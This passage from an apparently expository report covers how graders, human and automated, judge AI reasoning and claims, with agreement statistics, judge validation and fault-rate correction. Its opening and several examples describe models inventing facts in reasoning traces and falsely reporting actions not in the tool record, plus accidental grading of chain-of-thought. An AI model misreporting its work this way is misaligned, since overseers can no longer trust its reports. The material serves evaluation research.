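where *R* is the attempt's reward, *μ*ₜ and *μ*ₙ are the average rewards with and without reasoning, and *α* is the share of attempts that use reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and half the attempts use reasoning. If the model is right 50% of the time with reasoning and 80% without, the averages are 0 and 0.6. A correct attempt with reasoning then gets 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.7, compared with 1 if every attempt had used reasoning. A wrong one gets −1.3 instead of −1.

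Wang and colleagues report that their method gives better factual accuracy than other training methods on six question sets, without hurting performance in mathematics. No grader reads the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make it look sound. But a trace that invents a fact and still reaches the right answer earns a reward, as it does in ordinary training. The method makes harmful reasoning less likely overall but does nothing about a particular invented fact, such as the memory leak.

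False reports of actions are easier to deal with because they often appear in the final response, where a grader can check them against the tool record. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. This probably contributed to the lower deception rates in the table above, though the two models differ in many other ways.

In 2026 OpenAI still has a policy against directly grading reasoning text during reinforcement learning, though it had accidentally broken that policy with several models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of training episodes. To follow such a policy, a developer has to check both what its graders can read and what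 they are told to score, because a grader that sees the whole transcript may mark down an answer for something in the reasoning.

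## How well human graders agree

Anyone who compares models by their fault rates, or picks training data by grade, assumes that another grader would have given much the same labels. Across studies, agreement between human graders has ranged from barely better than chance to almost perfect. Some of that variation comes from differences in the texts and rubrics, and some from how the agreement coefficients work.

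### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which two graders give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement the graders would reach if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Multiplying the two graders' shares of each label and adding up the products gives *pₑ*.

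The table shows two sets of 100 claims. The graders agree on 92 claims in both.

| | Mostly sound claims | Half the claims faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the claim | 90 | 46 |
| Both fault it | 2 | 46 |
| Only grader A faults it | 4 | 4 |
| Only grader B faults it | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on faults | 33% | 92% |

When two graders agree on 92 of 100 claims, kappa depends on how many claims they pass. If most claims are sound and each grader passes 94 and faults 6, the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If half the claims are faulty and each grader passes 50, *pₑ* is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

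The last row is 2*F* / (2*F* + *D*), where *F* is the number of claims both graders fault and *D* is the number on which they disagree. It estimates how likely one grader is to fault a claim that the other faulted.

Cohen's kappa needs two graders who both label every claim, and in its basic form it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two graders, when some labels are missing, or when the labels have an order:

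α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. If the labels have an order, a disagreement counts for more when the two labels are further apart. Under the rubric's ranking, for example, a disagreement between "contradicted" and "entailed" would count for more than one between "marked inference" and "entailed". With two graders, complete labels and no order, alpha is almost the same as kappa. In both sets above, alpha and kappa match to two decimal places.

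Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't account for how rare a label is.

### When faults are rare

Kappa depends on how common faults are as well as on the graders' skill, so kappas from two studies are comparable only if faults were about equally common in both. For example, two graders might each catch 90% of faulty claims and wrongly fault 4% of sound ones, with independent mistakes. If half the claims are faulty, they will agree on 87% of all claims, with a kappa of 0.74. If only 5% are faulty, the same graders will agree on 92%, but kappa will fall to 0.46.

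A recent legal study shows how extreme the effect can be. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 reason about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's analysis has four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students read 60 responses and recorded whether each step was present. Their raw agreement was 97%, but kappa was only 0.14. (This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more graders.)

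Raina and colleagues call the low value a known artifact. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone predicts almost complete agreement. Their arithmetic is right, but the low value still matters because the students rarely agreed that a step was absent. The published averages imply that only 13 of the 720 labels were "absent", and that the students never all marked the same step absent. When one student marked a step absent, each of the others agreed only about 15% of the time. The study therefore shows that the students recognize a step that is present, but it had too few missing steps to show whether they would agree on one.

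The students also rated each step's comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, and most ratings were 4 or 5. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Even so, all three students ranked the three tested prompts in the same order. Ratings like these can support comparisons between prompts but are too unreliable to score a single response.

The same problem affects long traces. A random sample of 100 claims may contain no invented checks like "I checked the commit history". In that case, even perfect agreement does not show that the graders would recognize one. Researchers can add claims they already suspect are faulty and report the agreement on those separately. They should also publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

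### What borderline labels do to agreement

Agreement also falls when a rubric has labels for doubtful cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries of short passages by ten models from eight families. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, marked every part of a summary that they thought the passage did not support. Two or three annotators worked on each summary, and they gave each marked part one of these labels:

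- *Unwanted*: it contradicts the passage, or the passage neither supports nor implies it and it isn't true either.
- *Benign*: it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Questionable*: it is not clearly a hallucination, and people may classify it differently.

A summary with no marked parts is *consistent*. Any other summary gets the most serious label among its marked parts, from *benign* (the mildest) to *unwanted* (the most serious).

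In a summary of the worked example's log, "v2.3 probably caused the errors" would be benign because logic supports it. "v2.3 has a memory leak" has no clear label, because *unwanted* covers only unsupported claims that are false, and the annotator cannot tell whether this one is.

Alpha was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also included questionable as a third category. They conclude that borderline hallucinations are highly subjective and that a benchmark needs labels for them. The definition of *questionable* may have added to the disagreement, since annotators had to guess how other people would classify something. It would be easier for them to say whether they were unsure themselves.

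Counting the grey labels also changes how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 49.2% of its summaries containing them. It tied for seventh, at 83.6%, when benign and questionable hallucinations counted too.

The annotators labelled the summaries in two rounds. In the first they worked alone, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0. In the second they discussed their disagreements but were encouraged to keep their labels if confident, and agreement rose substantially. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced annotators miss hallucinations. If so, many of the early disagreements were oversights that a colleague could point out.

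The published alphas appear to measure how closely colleagues agreed after discussing their labels. Two graders working separately would agree less. Anyone planning to use single graders needs the first-round agreement, measured before discussion.

Bao and colleagues also tested twelve automated detectors on these summaries, counting both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 57.7%, where 50% is chance. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept a set of ten summaries of the same passage only if at least seven of them had divided a panel of five detectors. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%.

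Selection does not explain everything, because detectors outside the panel, including GPT-4 Turbo, the best of all twelve, did little better. The result shows that some summaries are hard for many detectors of that period, but not how often detectors fail on ordinary summaries.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

If each claim has one correct label, at least one grader is wrong whenever two graders disagree. So if they disagree on a share *d* of the claims, their average error rate is at least *d*/2. Two graders who agree on 92% of claims therefore have an average error rate of at least 4%, but it could be far higher if they make the same mistakes. For example, two engineers might both wrongly pass sentence 4 because it sounds right.

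*DeepFact*, which accepts an inference only if it is transparent and logically valid, measured accuracy directly. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area they had published in, and a model wrote a report on each question. The specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and labelled the important or risky claims in them as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A single claim can take hours to check because the evidence may be spread over several papers.

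A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. For four in five of these, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The others were narrow claims that the cited source confirmed. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. Since only a fifth of the tests were sound claims, the specialists must have mislabelled at least 24% of the planted errors. If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, as Mukherjee and colleagues found in mathematics, the specialists may have missed a larger share of real ones.

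Measuring agreement between graders might not have revealed the problem. If two graders with this accuracy chose between two labels and made independent mistakes, they would agree on only 52% of claims, which would be a clear warning. But if they missed the same errors, they would agree on every claim and still be wrong about 39% of them.

The researchers then changed the task from labelling to auditing:

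1. A model checks each claim and compares its verdict with the current label.
2. If the two differ, the model proposes a new label, with its evidence and reasons.
3. A specialist compares this case with the reasons for the current label and keeps whichever is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels, and only then score the model against them.

After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. Auditing is probably easier than labelling from scratch because the specialist can start from evidence that someone has already found. But each round also used a stronger model, so the gain does not come from the procedure alone. An audit reopens a claim only when the model disagrees with its label, so an error that the model and the specialist share goes uncorrected.

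Hidden tests would work equally well for reasoning text. A supervisor could add "I restarted the server and the errors stopped" to a trace whose tool record shows no restart, and count how many graders catch the false claim.

### How the task affects agreement

Graders agree most when someone has already established the right answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) covers 827 Arabic questions with responses from 17 models. Two annotators compared each response with a verified answer and its supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

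The annotators labelled a response a hallucination if it stated an invented claim as fact, and an error if it gave a wrong answer but expressed uncertainty. This is close to the distinction between a false claim stated as fact and an open guess, so people can apply such a distinction very consistently, at least when they can see the correct answer.

In a second set of 4,000 Arabic answers, graders agreed less when there were more labels to choose from. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

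Agreement was much lower when annotators had to search for the evidence and decide whether it was strong enough. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson extracted 560 claims from model-written answers to questions about the news. Four freelance annotators, who had passed a screening test, checked each claim against nine or ten articles, and one of the researchers labelled the claims separately. A claim counted as supported if the articles stated or strongly implied it.

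Alpha was 0.49, the same as for attribution in REVEAL. Annotators could tick a box if they were unsure, with no penalty. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody ticked it and 0.38 for the rest. Ticking the box takes almost no time and helps identify the claims most likely to need a second opinion. But an alpha of 0.68 is still modest, so graders can disagree even when they feel sure.

The final labels may be more accurate than the agreement between annotators suggests. The majority decided the label for most claims, and the researcher decided the rest. Information already confirmed in an earlier dataset covered 79 of the claims, and 78 of those had the final label "supported". This check included only confirmed information, so it doesn't show how well the annotators recognized unsupported claims.

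Agreement was lowest in a study of reasoning style. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 34 traces from each of two related models, one trained to reason at length and one not. The annotators classified each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other.

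One of these traces considers whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". The model mentions the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", then rejects the conclusion because burning plastic is harmful. One annotator labelled the trace "everyday" and the other labelled it "mixed". They could easily have noticed the same things and differed only about whether one mention of logic was enough to make the trace "mixed".

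Ozeki and colleagues tested this explanation. The annotators had also recorded whether each trace contained explicit signs of logic, of everyday interpretation and of uncertainty, so the researchers used a fixed rule to calculate new labels from these records. For example, a trace was labelled "formal" if it contained only signs of logic. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other model.

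They conclude that the annotators mostly saw the same signs in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, whereas the other model's traces were ambiguous. With 34 traces each, these kappas could easily be off by 0.2, so the contrast between the two models is tentative. The method is still worth copying. A grader can record separately whether a sentence contains a hedge, which claim the hedge covers and which line of the log supports the claim, and a program can work out the label from those answers.

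### Carelessness, vague rules and differences of judgement

Graders can disagree because one was careless, the rules were vague, or they judge the same evidence differently. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed their disputed claims and attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how the annotators read the claim or the evidence.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
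|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A grader changes the label after seeing the line the other grader used | A second look, or more graders |
| A vague rule | Disputes cluster on one pair of labels, and each grader is consistent | Rewrite the rule and test it on new claims |
| A difference of judgement | The graders accept the same evidence and the same reading of the rule, and still differ | Record both labels |

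Some disagreements between graders are reading errors. A grader who faults "The deployment finished at 14:02" because he misread the log as 14:20 will correct the label as soon as a colleague points to the entry. Others, like the "must have" disputes in the earlier pilot example, need a clearer rule. But if one engineer thinks the timing of the rollback makes v2.3 the likely cause, and another doubts it because he has seen many outages end by coincidence, neither rereading the log nor a clearer rule will settle the disagreement.

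Having each grader relabel a few of the same claims some weeks later, without seeing the earlier labels, helps to identify carelessness. If graders contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise, and combining several graders' labels will reduce it, as averaging did for the ICD 203 raters. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the cause is either the rule or their judgement.

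People often disagree about ordinary inferences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings per sentence pair and found that some disagreements recur with new raters. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of several thousand examples in ChaosNLI, published in 2020, so that researchers could study the whole spread of opinion.

Measuring how graders split on a single claim takes many labels. When opinion is evenly divided, the share of graders who choose a label has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five graders and 5 points with 100. A three-to-two split among five graders is therefore weak evidence that engineers in general disagree about the claim. Five labels on each of several hundred claims can still show which kinds of claim people dispute.

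Trained graders may disagree less than the raters in these two projects, but FaithBench suggests that training does not eliminate disagreement. Its experts still disagreed about borderline cases after discussing their labels.

### When to settle a dispute and when to keep it

When a fact or a rule can settle a dispute between graders, the dispute should go to an adjudicator, because storing both labels would only preserve a mistake. For example, the tool record shows whether the model checked the commit history, and the rubric defines "errors" as "error rate".

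Adjudication is also necessary when someone needs a single label, such as for an answer key or to decide whether a text goes into a training set. For the set of 4,000 Arabic answers, disputed items went back to an expert in the subject. Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label for 81% of their claims. They used the researcher's own label for the rest, where there was no majority, the claim needed further articles, or the annotators had made a mistake. This is practical, but it makes one person's judgement the standard for almost a fifth of the data.

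The *DeepFact* results support giving the adjudicator both sides' evidence and reasons. It is also sensible to hide who gave each label and how many people chose it, because an adjudicator who sees a majority may follow it. If the reasons are equally good, the rubric's tie-break rule applies.

When careful graders have the same evidence and read the rule the same way but still disagree, the spread of their grades is worth keeping. Forcing a consensus would hide that another team might have chosen differently. The fault rate for a text is then the share of graders who found a fault in each claim or sentence, averaged over the text.

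Suppose ten engineers grade the worked example and agree on everything except sentence 7, "The rollback fixed it". Six think the log makes this likely and label it an unmarked inference. The other four think the log doesn't make it likely and label it a falsely factual claim. Under the rule that passes all reasonable inferences, a majority vote passes the sentence, and the fault rate is 2 in 6, or 33%. Averaging the ten graders' fault counts gives 2.4 in 6, or 40%.

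Under the rubric's own rule, which passes inferences only if they are marked, both labels in this dispute count as faults, so the rate is 50% either way. Disputes about how likely v2.3 is to be the cause don't change whether sentence 3 passes either, because a marked inference and an open guess both pass. Graders can therefore save their time for disputes about whether the evidence entails or contradicts a claim, whether the wording marks it as an inference, and whether the model did what it reported.

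## How well automated graders match human ones

Researchers usually test an automated grader against human labels, so disagreement among people limits what the test can show. If two careful engineers agree with a kappa of 0.7, a grader that agrees with each of them at 0.7 does as well as a third engineer would.

### How each kind of grader reaches a verdict

An entailment classifier is a model that developers train on pairs of texts with labels such as "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral". It takes the evidence and one claim, and gives each label a probability. For the log in the worked example and the claim "The rollback fixed it", it might give 0.55 to "entailed", 0.40 to "neutral" and 0.05 to "contradicted" (invented numbers). The user picks the probability of "entailed" that a claim needs to pass. This claim would pass with a threshold of 0.5 but fail with 0.7, so the threshold works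 like the written standard in a rubric. Classifiers are fast and cost little to run, but their output doesn't include reasons. Their training labels also determine what counts as entailment, so a new standard may require new training data.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the rubric, the evidence and the claim, then writes a label and usually a short reason. The reason makes misreadings easier to find, although it may not reflect what caused the label. Developers can change the grading standard by editing the prompt.

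A search agent is a judge that can look for evidence by writing a query, reading the results, and either searching again or giving a verdict. Fan and colleagues' judge, which looks up cited sources, works roughly like this. A search agent can check claims that a model makes from memory, but it may call a true claim unsupported if it stops searching too soon. Searching can also lead to wrong verdicts when the judge should use only a fixed set of evidence. In the worked example, an agent might find a report of a memory leak in some other product's v2.3 and accept sentence 4 because of it.

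Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, avoid this problem when they grade agents that use websites through screenshots. In one example, a user asks what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent answers that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but its search had returned only loosely related pages, such as one on "Diabetes Burnout". A judge with web access might find a page that supports the answer and pass it. The *EVIDENT* judge sees only the agent's screenshots and works in three stages:

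1. It lists what is visible in the screenshots, including text, prices, icons and images.
2. It matches items on the list to the claims in the answer and to the facts that the agent needed to check.
3. It decides whether the matched items support each claim and each required fact.

### Scores on groundedness

Older automated graders did badly at judging support. Most of REVEAL's language-model verifiers passed nearly every inference, and FaithBench's detectors scored close to chance on summaries chosen to be difficult.

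In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer grading methods. The models being graded look at an image, write a rationale, and decide whether the image persuades viewers of a message such as "Make coffee at home". A rationale is grounded if the image supports its main claims and interpretations. Three people labelled a sample of rationales, and the researchers compared each method's labels with the majority label.

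| Method | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score between image and text | 49.8% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, strict check of each single fact | 65.3% | 0.10 |
| The same, with a pass mark of 60% of the facts | 55.6% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, one verdict on the whole rationale | 57.1% | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one verdict, with new guidelines and five examples | 80.1% | 0.42 |

Checking each fact separately caught more ungrounded rationales than the other GPT-5 methods, but it also rejected many rationales that people accepted. For example, a rationale might say that a masked figure creates a sense of danger. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a strict fact-checker would fail it because it isn't a visible fact. Lowering the pass mark eliminated most of the false alarms but also let more ungrounded rationales through.

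The large gain in the last row came from three changes made at once, so the study doesn't show how much the newer model contributed. The researchers had noticed that GPT-5 accepted "security personnel" as a description of people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. Their new guidelines separate what the image shows from what someone might infer from it, and require quoted text to match exactly. In one example they gave the judge, a rationale fails because it quotes a sign as "Turn your Clutter into Treasure!", which is what the sign should have said, and omits a garbled extra phrase that appears on it.

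### Whether the judge is stricter than people

Lee, Kim and colleagues then tested the new judge on 300 fresh rationales.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejects | 33 | 20 |

In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the judge rejected a rationale that most of the people had accepted. The researchers conclude that the judge is conservative and suggest using it to screen for grounded rationales. The judge rejected 53 rationales overall and people rejected 29, but people accepted 271 of the 300, so the judge had about nine times as many chances to reject a good rationale as to accept a bad one. It rejected 12% of the rationales people had accepted (33 of 271) and accepted 31% of the ones they had rejected (9 of 29).

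People accepted 96.4% of the rationales that the judge accepted, only 6.1 percentage points above the 90.3% they accepted across all 300. Screening with this judge would reduce the share of ungrounded rationales from 9.7% to 3.6%, but would also discard one in eight grounded ones.

### Other comparisons with people

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave models mathematics problems, many of them impossible, such as counting the licence plates that have two different letters that are also the same. They used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each model had tried to solve the problem or had called it unsolvable. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 traces. The judge's kappa with each of them was 0.94, and their kappa with each other was 0.96.

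The paper describes this label as the dominant behaviour of the trace, but the judge's prompt bases it on the solver's final position. If a solver calculates for forty steps and then calls the problem contradictory, the dominant behaviour is solving, but the final position is "unsolvable". The annotators worked from the same prompt, so the high kappa shows that they and the judge applied it alike, but not whether the label measures dominant behaviour or final position.

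Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, used a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check mathematics solutions against rubrics written for each problem. A typical rubric item is that the solution expands a certain product correctly. The model judged whether the solution met each item and which step the item referred to. Two of the authors labelled 664 items from 100 solutions, and their yes-or-no answers matched the model's on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). When both the authors and the model identified a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

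The second figure is lower, but chance agreement is also less likely when there are more than two options to choose from. Solutions in another part of the study averaged about five steps. If all five were equally likely to be chosen, chance agreement would be 20%, and the corrected figure would be (0.807 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.76. This is only a rough estimate, but it matches the corrected figure for the yes-or-no answers.

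Nam and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 126 runs by screen-operating agents. The judge decided whether the agent had completed the task, whether it had seen the evidence it needed, and whether its final claims stayed within that evidence. Agreement was 91.3%, with a kappa of 0.86.

| Study | Question | Agreement | Kappa with people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
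| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Does the decision follow from the rationale? | 99.6% (balanced) | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Xiros and colleagues | Did the model treat the problem as solvable? | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Nam and colleagues | Did the agent succeed, and on what evidence? | 91.3% | 0.86 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Does the solution meet the rubric item? | 89.3% | 0.76 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Which step does the item refer to? | 80.7% | – | – |
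| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Is the rationale grounded in the image? | 86.0% | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The 86.0% figure comes from the 300 fresh rationales, but the kappa next to it comes from the original sample. The kappa for the fresh rationales is almost the same.

Average scores can hide this kind of disagreement. If a grader faults ten sound answers and misses ten faulty ones, its overall fault rate will be correct even though it misgraded twenty answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and three people score a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score for groundedness was within 0.035 of the human average, but the researchers describe its overall alignment with the raters as only slight to moderate.

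### Whether agreement falls as questions need more inference

The table suggests that agreement falls when the grader has to decide whether evidence is good enough. Agreement is high in the top row, even though judging whether a decision follows from a rationale involves inference. These rationales usually state their verdict outright, for example that an image "fails to be persuasive", so the judge only has to read it. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that a small entailment classifier did almost as well as GPT-5 at this, with a kappa of 0.95.

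Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the texts and the human graders stay the same. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 99.6% when judging whether the decision followed and 57.1% when judging groundedness. Unlike kappa, balanced accuracy doesn't fall just because faults are rare. The human graders also agreed less about groundedness. Nam and colleagues saw a similar pattern. People and the judge nearly always agreed on whether the agent had completed the task, and most disagreements were about evidence in visual tasks.

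In both comparisons, the harder question also required the judge to interpret images, so some of the drop may come from misread images. Comparing the studies with each other is even less reliable, because they used different judges and subjects, and faults were more common in some than in others. In three of the four studies in the table, the authors supplied some or all of the human labels, and they knew what the labels were supposed to capture.

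None of these studies asked a judge to distinguish reasonable inferences from inventions in a text like the worked example, or to identify which inferences the wording marks as inferences. A direct test would ask the same judge and the same people several questions about the same claims, such as whether the log records the event, whether the log makes the claim likely, and whether the wording shows that the claim is an inference.

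### Different estimates of likelihood

Automated graders and people may estimate likelihood differently. Kamath and colleagues had eight models rate everyday inferences 30 times each. The models' typical ratings were close to people's for very likely and very unlikely inferences, but not for those in between. The models' ratings also varied less than people's. For every inference, Gemini 3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the ratings from 25 to 30 people.

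Asking one automated judge repeatedly is no substitute for asking several people. If six engineers in ten think the log makes "The rollback fixed it" likely, the judge may still give the same label in all ten runs. Xie and colleagues found that repeated runs of their judge agreed with each other 98.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% agreement between the judge and people.

To test for this problem, developers can collect ratings from several people on claims of middling likelihood and compare their average and spread with the judge's. Kamath and colleagues found that the obvious fixes don't help much. More reasoning effort never changed a model's typical rating significantly. Increasing the randomness of the output often produced gibberish before it produced human-like variation. Combining the ratings of all eight models brought them closer to people's, but a gap remained.

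A panel of model judges from different developers is only a partial remedy, so developers also need human graders. They can't rely on a judge's own scores to pick out the difficult claims, because models rarely give a medium rating. It is safer to send human graders every claim of a kind that people often dispute, such as an unqualified statement about a cause.

### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

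An automated judge may lack information that the human graders have. Suppose that at the engineer's company, a rollback also empties the cache. An engineer there would accept "The cache was empty at 14:21", but a judge given only the log would fault it. Adding the missing fact to the prompt and grading the claim again tests whether that gap caused the disagreement. If the verdict changes, such facts belong in the evidence base, since human graders from outside the company will need them too. A search agent can find missing public facts but not a company's private procedures.

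Sometimes a judge with the necessary knowledge errs because it never receives the evidence. In one case from Nam and colleagues, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the first stage had left the relevant details off its list, so the later stages could not recover them. Comparing the list with the original screenshots reveals such errors, and fixing the extraction corrects them.

In another of their cases, the agent relied on search results about a city's alerts. The human annotator and GPT accepted this evidence, while Qwen and Gemini required the agent to open the city's own alerts page. Every grader had the same evidence, so giving them more would not help. The rubric has to specify whether search results are enough.

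### Position and length

A judge may overlook evidence in the middle of a long record, or give a claim more credit because it comes first or has more words around it. Many pairs in *RubricBench* were difficult because the worse response was longer or better formatted.

Nam and colleagues measured agreement with people for runs of different lengths, using the same judge model and two of several ways to present the evidence:

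| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Screenshots from the whole run | 72% | 64% | 68% |

Agreement didn't fall steadily with run length in either row. It depended on whether the judge had to find the evidence in raw screenshots, and the list helped even on short runs.

To test for position effects, developers can move the same claim to the start, middle and end of a text, or reorder the documents, as long as this doesn't change the meaning. To test for length effects, they can add neutral words to the claim. The verdict should stay the same. If it doesn't, they can have the judge extract the relevant evidence first and grade one claim at a time. When a judge compares two texts, running the comparison in both orders and discarding verdicts that flip removes most of the position effect.

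### Judges from the same family as the text

A judge may favour text from its own model family. Farinas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both as their judge and as one of the models under test, so they checked the ranking with a panel that included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B.

To test whether a judge favors its own model family, researchers can use human labels to measure its error rates on each family's text and compare them. High scores for its own family don't prove bias, because that text may really be better. Suppose two models, one from the judge's family, both have faults in 5% of their claims, and the judge catches 80% of the faults in each. If it wrongly faults 4% of the sound claims from its own family and 10% of those from the other, it will report fault rates of 7.8% and 13.5% for two equally good models.

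The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a developer whose models are not being tested. If the comparison includes models from every major developer, it is better to use a panel of judges from different developers or a separate correction for each model. Nam and colleagues rescored their agents with three judges, each from a different developer. All three judges gave the commercial agents higher average scores than the open ones. The exact scores and individual verdicts differed, however, so a comparison between two closely matched agents would need more care.

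### Validating a judge

Before using a judge, developers should test it on the kind of text it will grade:

1. Finish the prompt first. Keep any claims used as examples in the prompt out of the test.
2. Run the judge and sample by label, for instance 100 claims from each label it gave. A purely random sample contains few faults. The 300 rationales above included only 29 that people rejected. Record how common each label was in the full set, so that the results can be weighted correctly later.
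3. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the judge's labels or the name of the model that wrote the text. They should preferably not be the people who wrote the prompt. Report how well they agree before they settle their differences.
4. Measure errors in both directions: the share of faults the judge catches and the share of sound claims it passes. With several labels, publish the full table of counts.
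5. Run the judge several times on some of the same claims, to see how much its labels vary.
6. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the type of text. Compare the old and new labels claim by claim, because two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

Nam and colleagues had three people review all 27 runs by a Gemini agent that the judge had labelled as successful but missing required evidence. All three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of them, so the judge's flags were mostly right. Because the review covered only flagged runs, it does not show how many such runs the judge missed. Measuring that requires their wider comparison on 126 runs.

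Step 6 also applies when the judge stays the same. Farinas and colleagues found that the software and service running their chatbot affected how well the judge agreed with people about correctness, but not about groundedness. Developers who have used the old test claims to improve the prompt need new claims, as they do after revising the rubric.

### Correcting a reported fault rate

A fault rate from a judge includes its false alarms and leaves out the faults it missed. The two errors rarely cancel, but developers who know how common they are can correct for them. If *d* is the true fault rate, *s* the share of faults the judge catches and *f* the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, then

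flagged share = *s* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)

and therefore

*d* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of faults (*s* = 0.80) and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims (*f* = 0.10). If it flags 12% of all claims, the estimated share of faulty claims is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 2.9%. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 120, of which only about 23 are faulty, and misses about six faulty ones.

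This estimate is fragile because it depends on the small gap between 12% and 10%. If the judge really flags 8% of sound claims, the true rate is 5.6%, and if it flags 12% of them, the true rate is zero. The approximate standard error is

SE(*d*) = √(Var(flagged share) + (1 − *d*)² Var(*f*) + *d*² Var(*s*)) / (*s* − *f*)

where each variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a share *p* measured on *n* claims. The table shows 95% ranges when the judge has flagged 120 of 1,000 claims, for validation samples of different sizes. Negative values count as zero.

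| Faulty claims in the sample | Sound claims in the sample | Range for the true fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0–14.8% |
| 500 | 50 | 0–14.8% |
| 50 | 500 | 0–7.5% |
| *s* and *f* known exactly | | 0–5.7% |

With 50 sound and 50 faulty claims, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about five times the estimate. Adding faulty claims to the sample barely narrows this range, because *d*² is tiny when faults are rare. Adding sound claims narrows it much more, but even knowing the judge's error rates exactly would not rule out a true rate of zero.

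When faults are rare, it is better to have people check the judge's labels on the text itself. They could label all 120 flagged claims and a random 200 of the 880 that the judge passed. Suppose they find 23 faults in the first group and one in the second. One fault in 200 implies about 4.4 among the 880, so the estimated total is 27.4 in 1,000, or 2.7%. Finding one fault in 200 is also compatible with a rate of up to about 2.8% among the passed claims, so the true rate for all 1,000 is probably between 2.3% and 4.7%. Lee, Kim and colleagues estimate that judging one rationale costs $0.60 with three people and $0.017 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, having three people label each of the 320 claims would cost $192, and having the judge label all 1,000 would cost $17.

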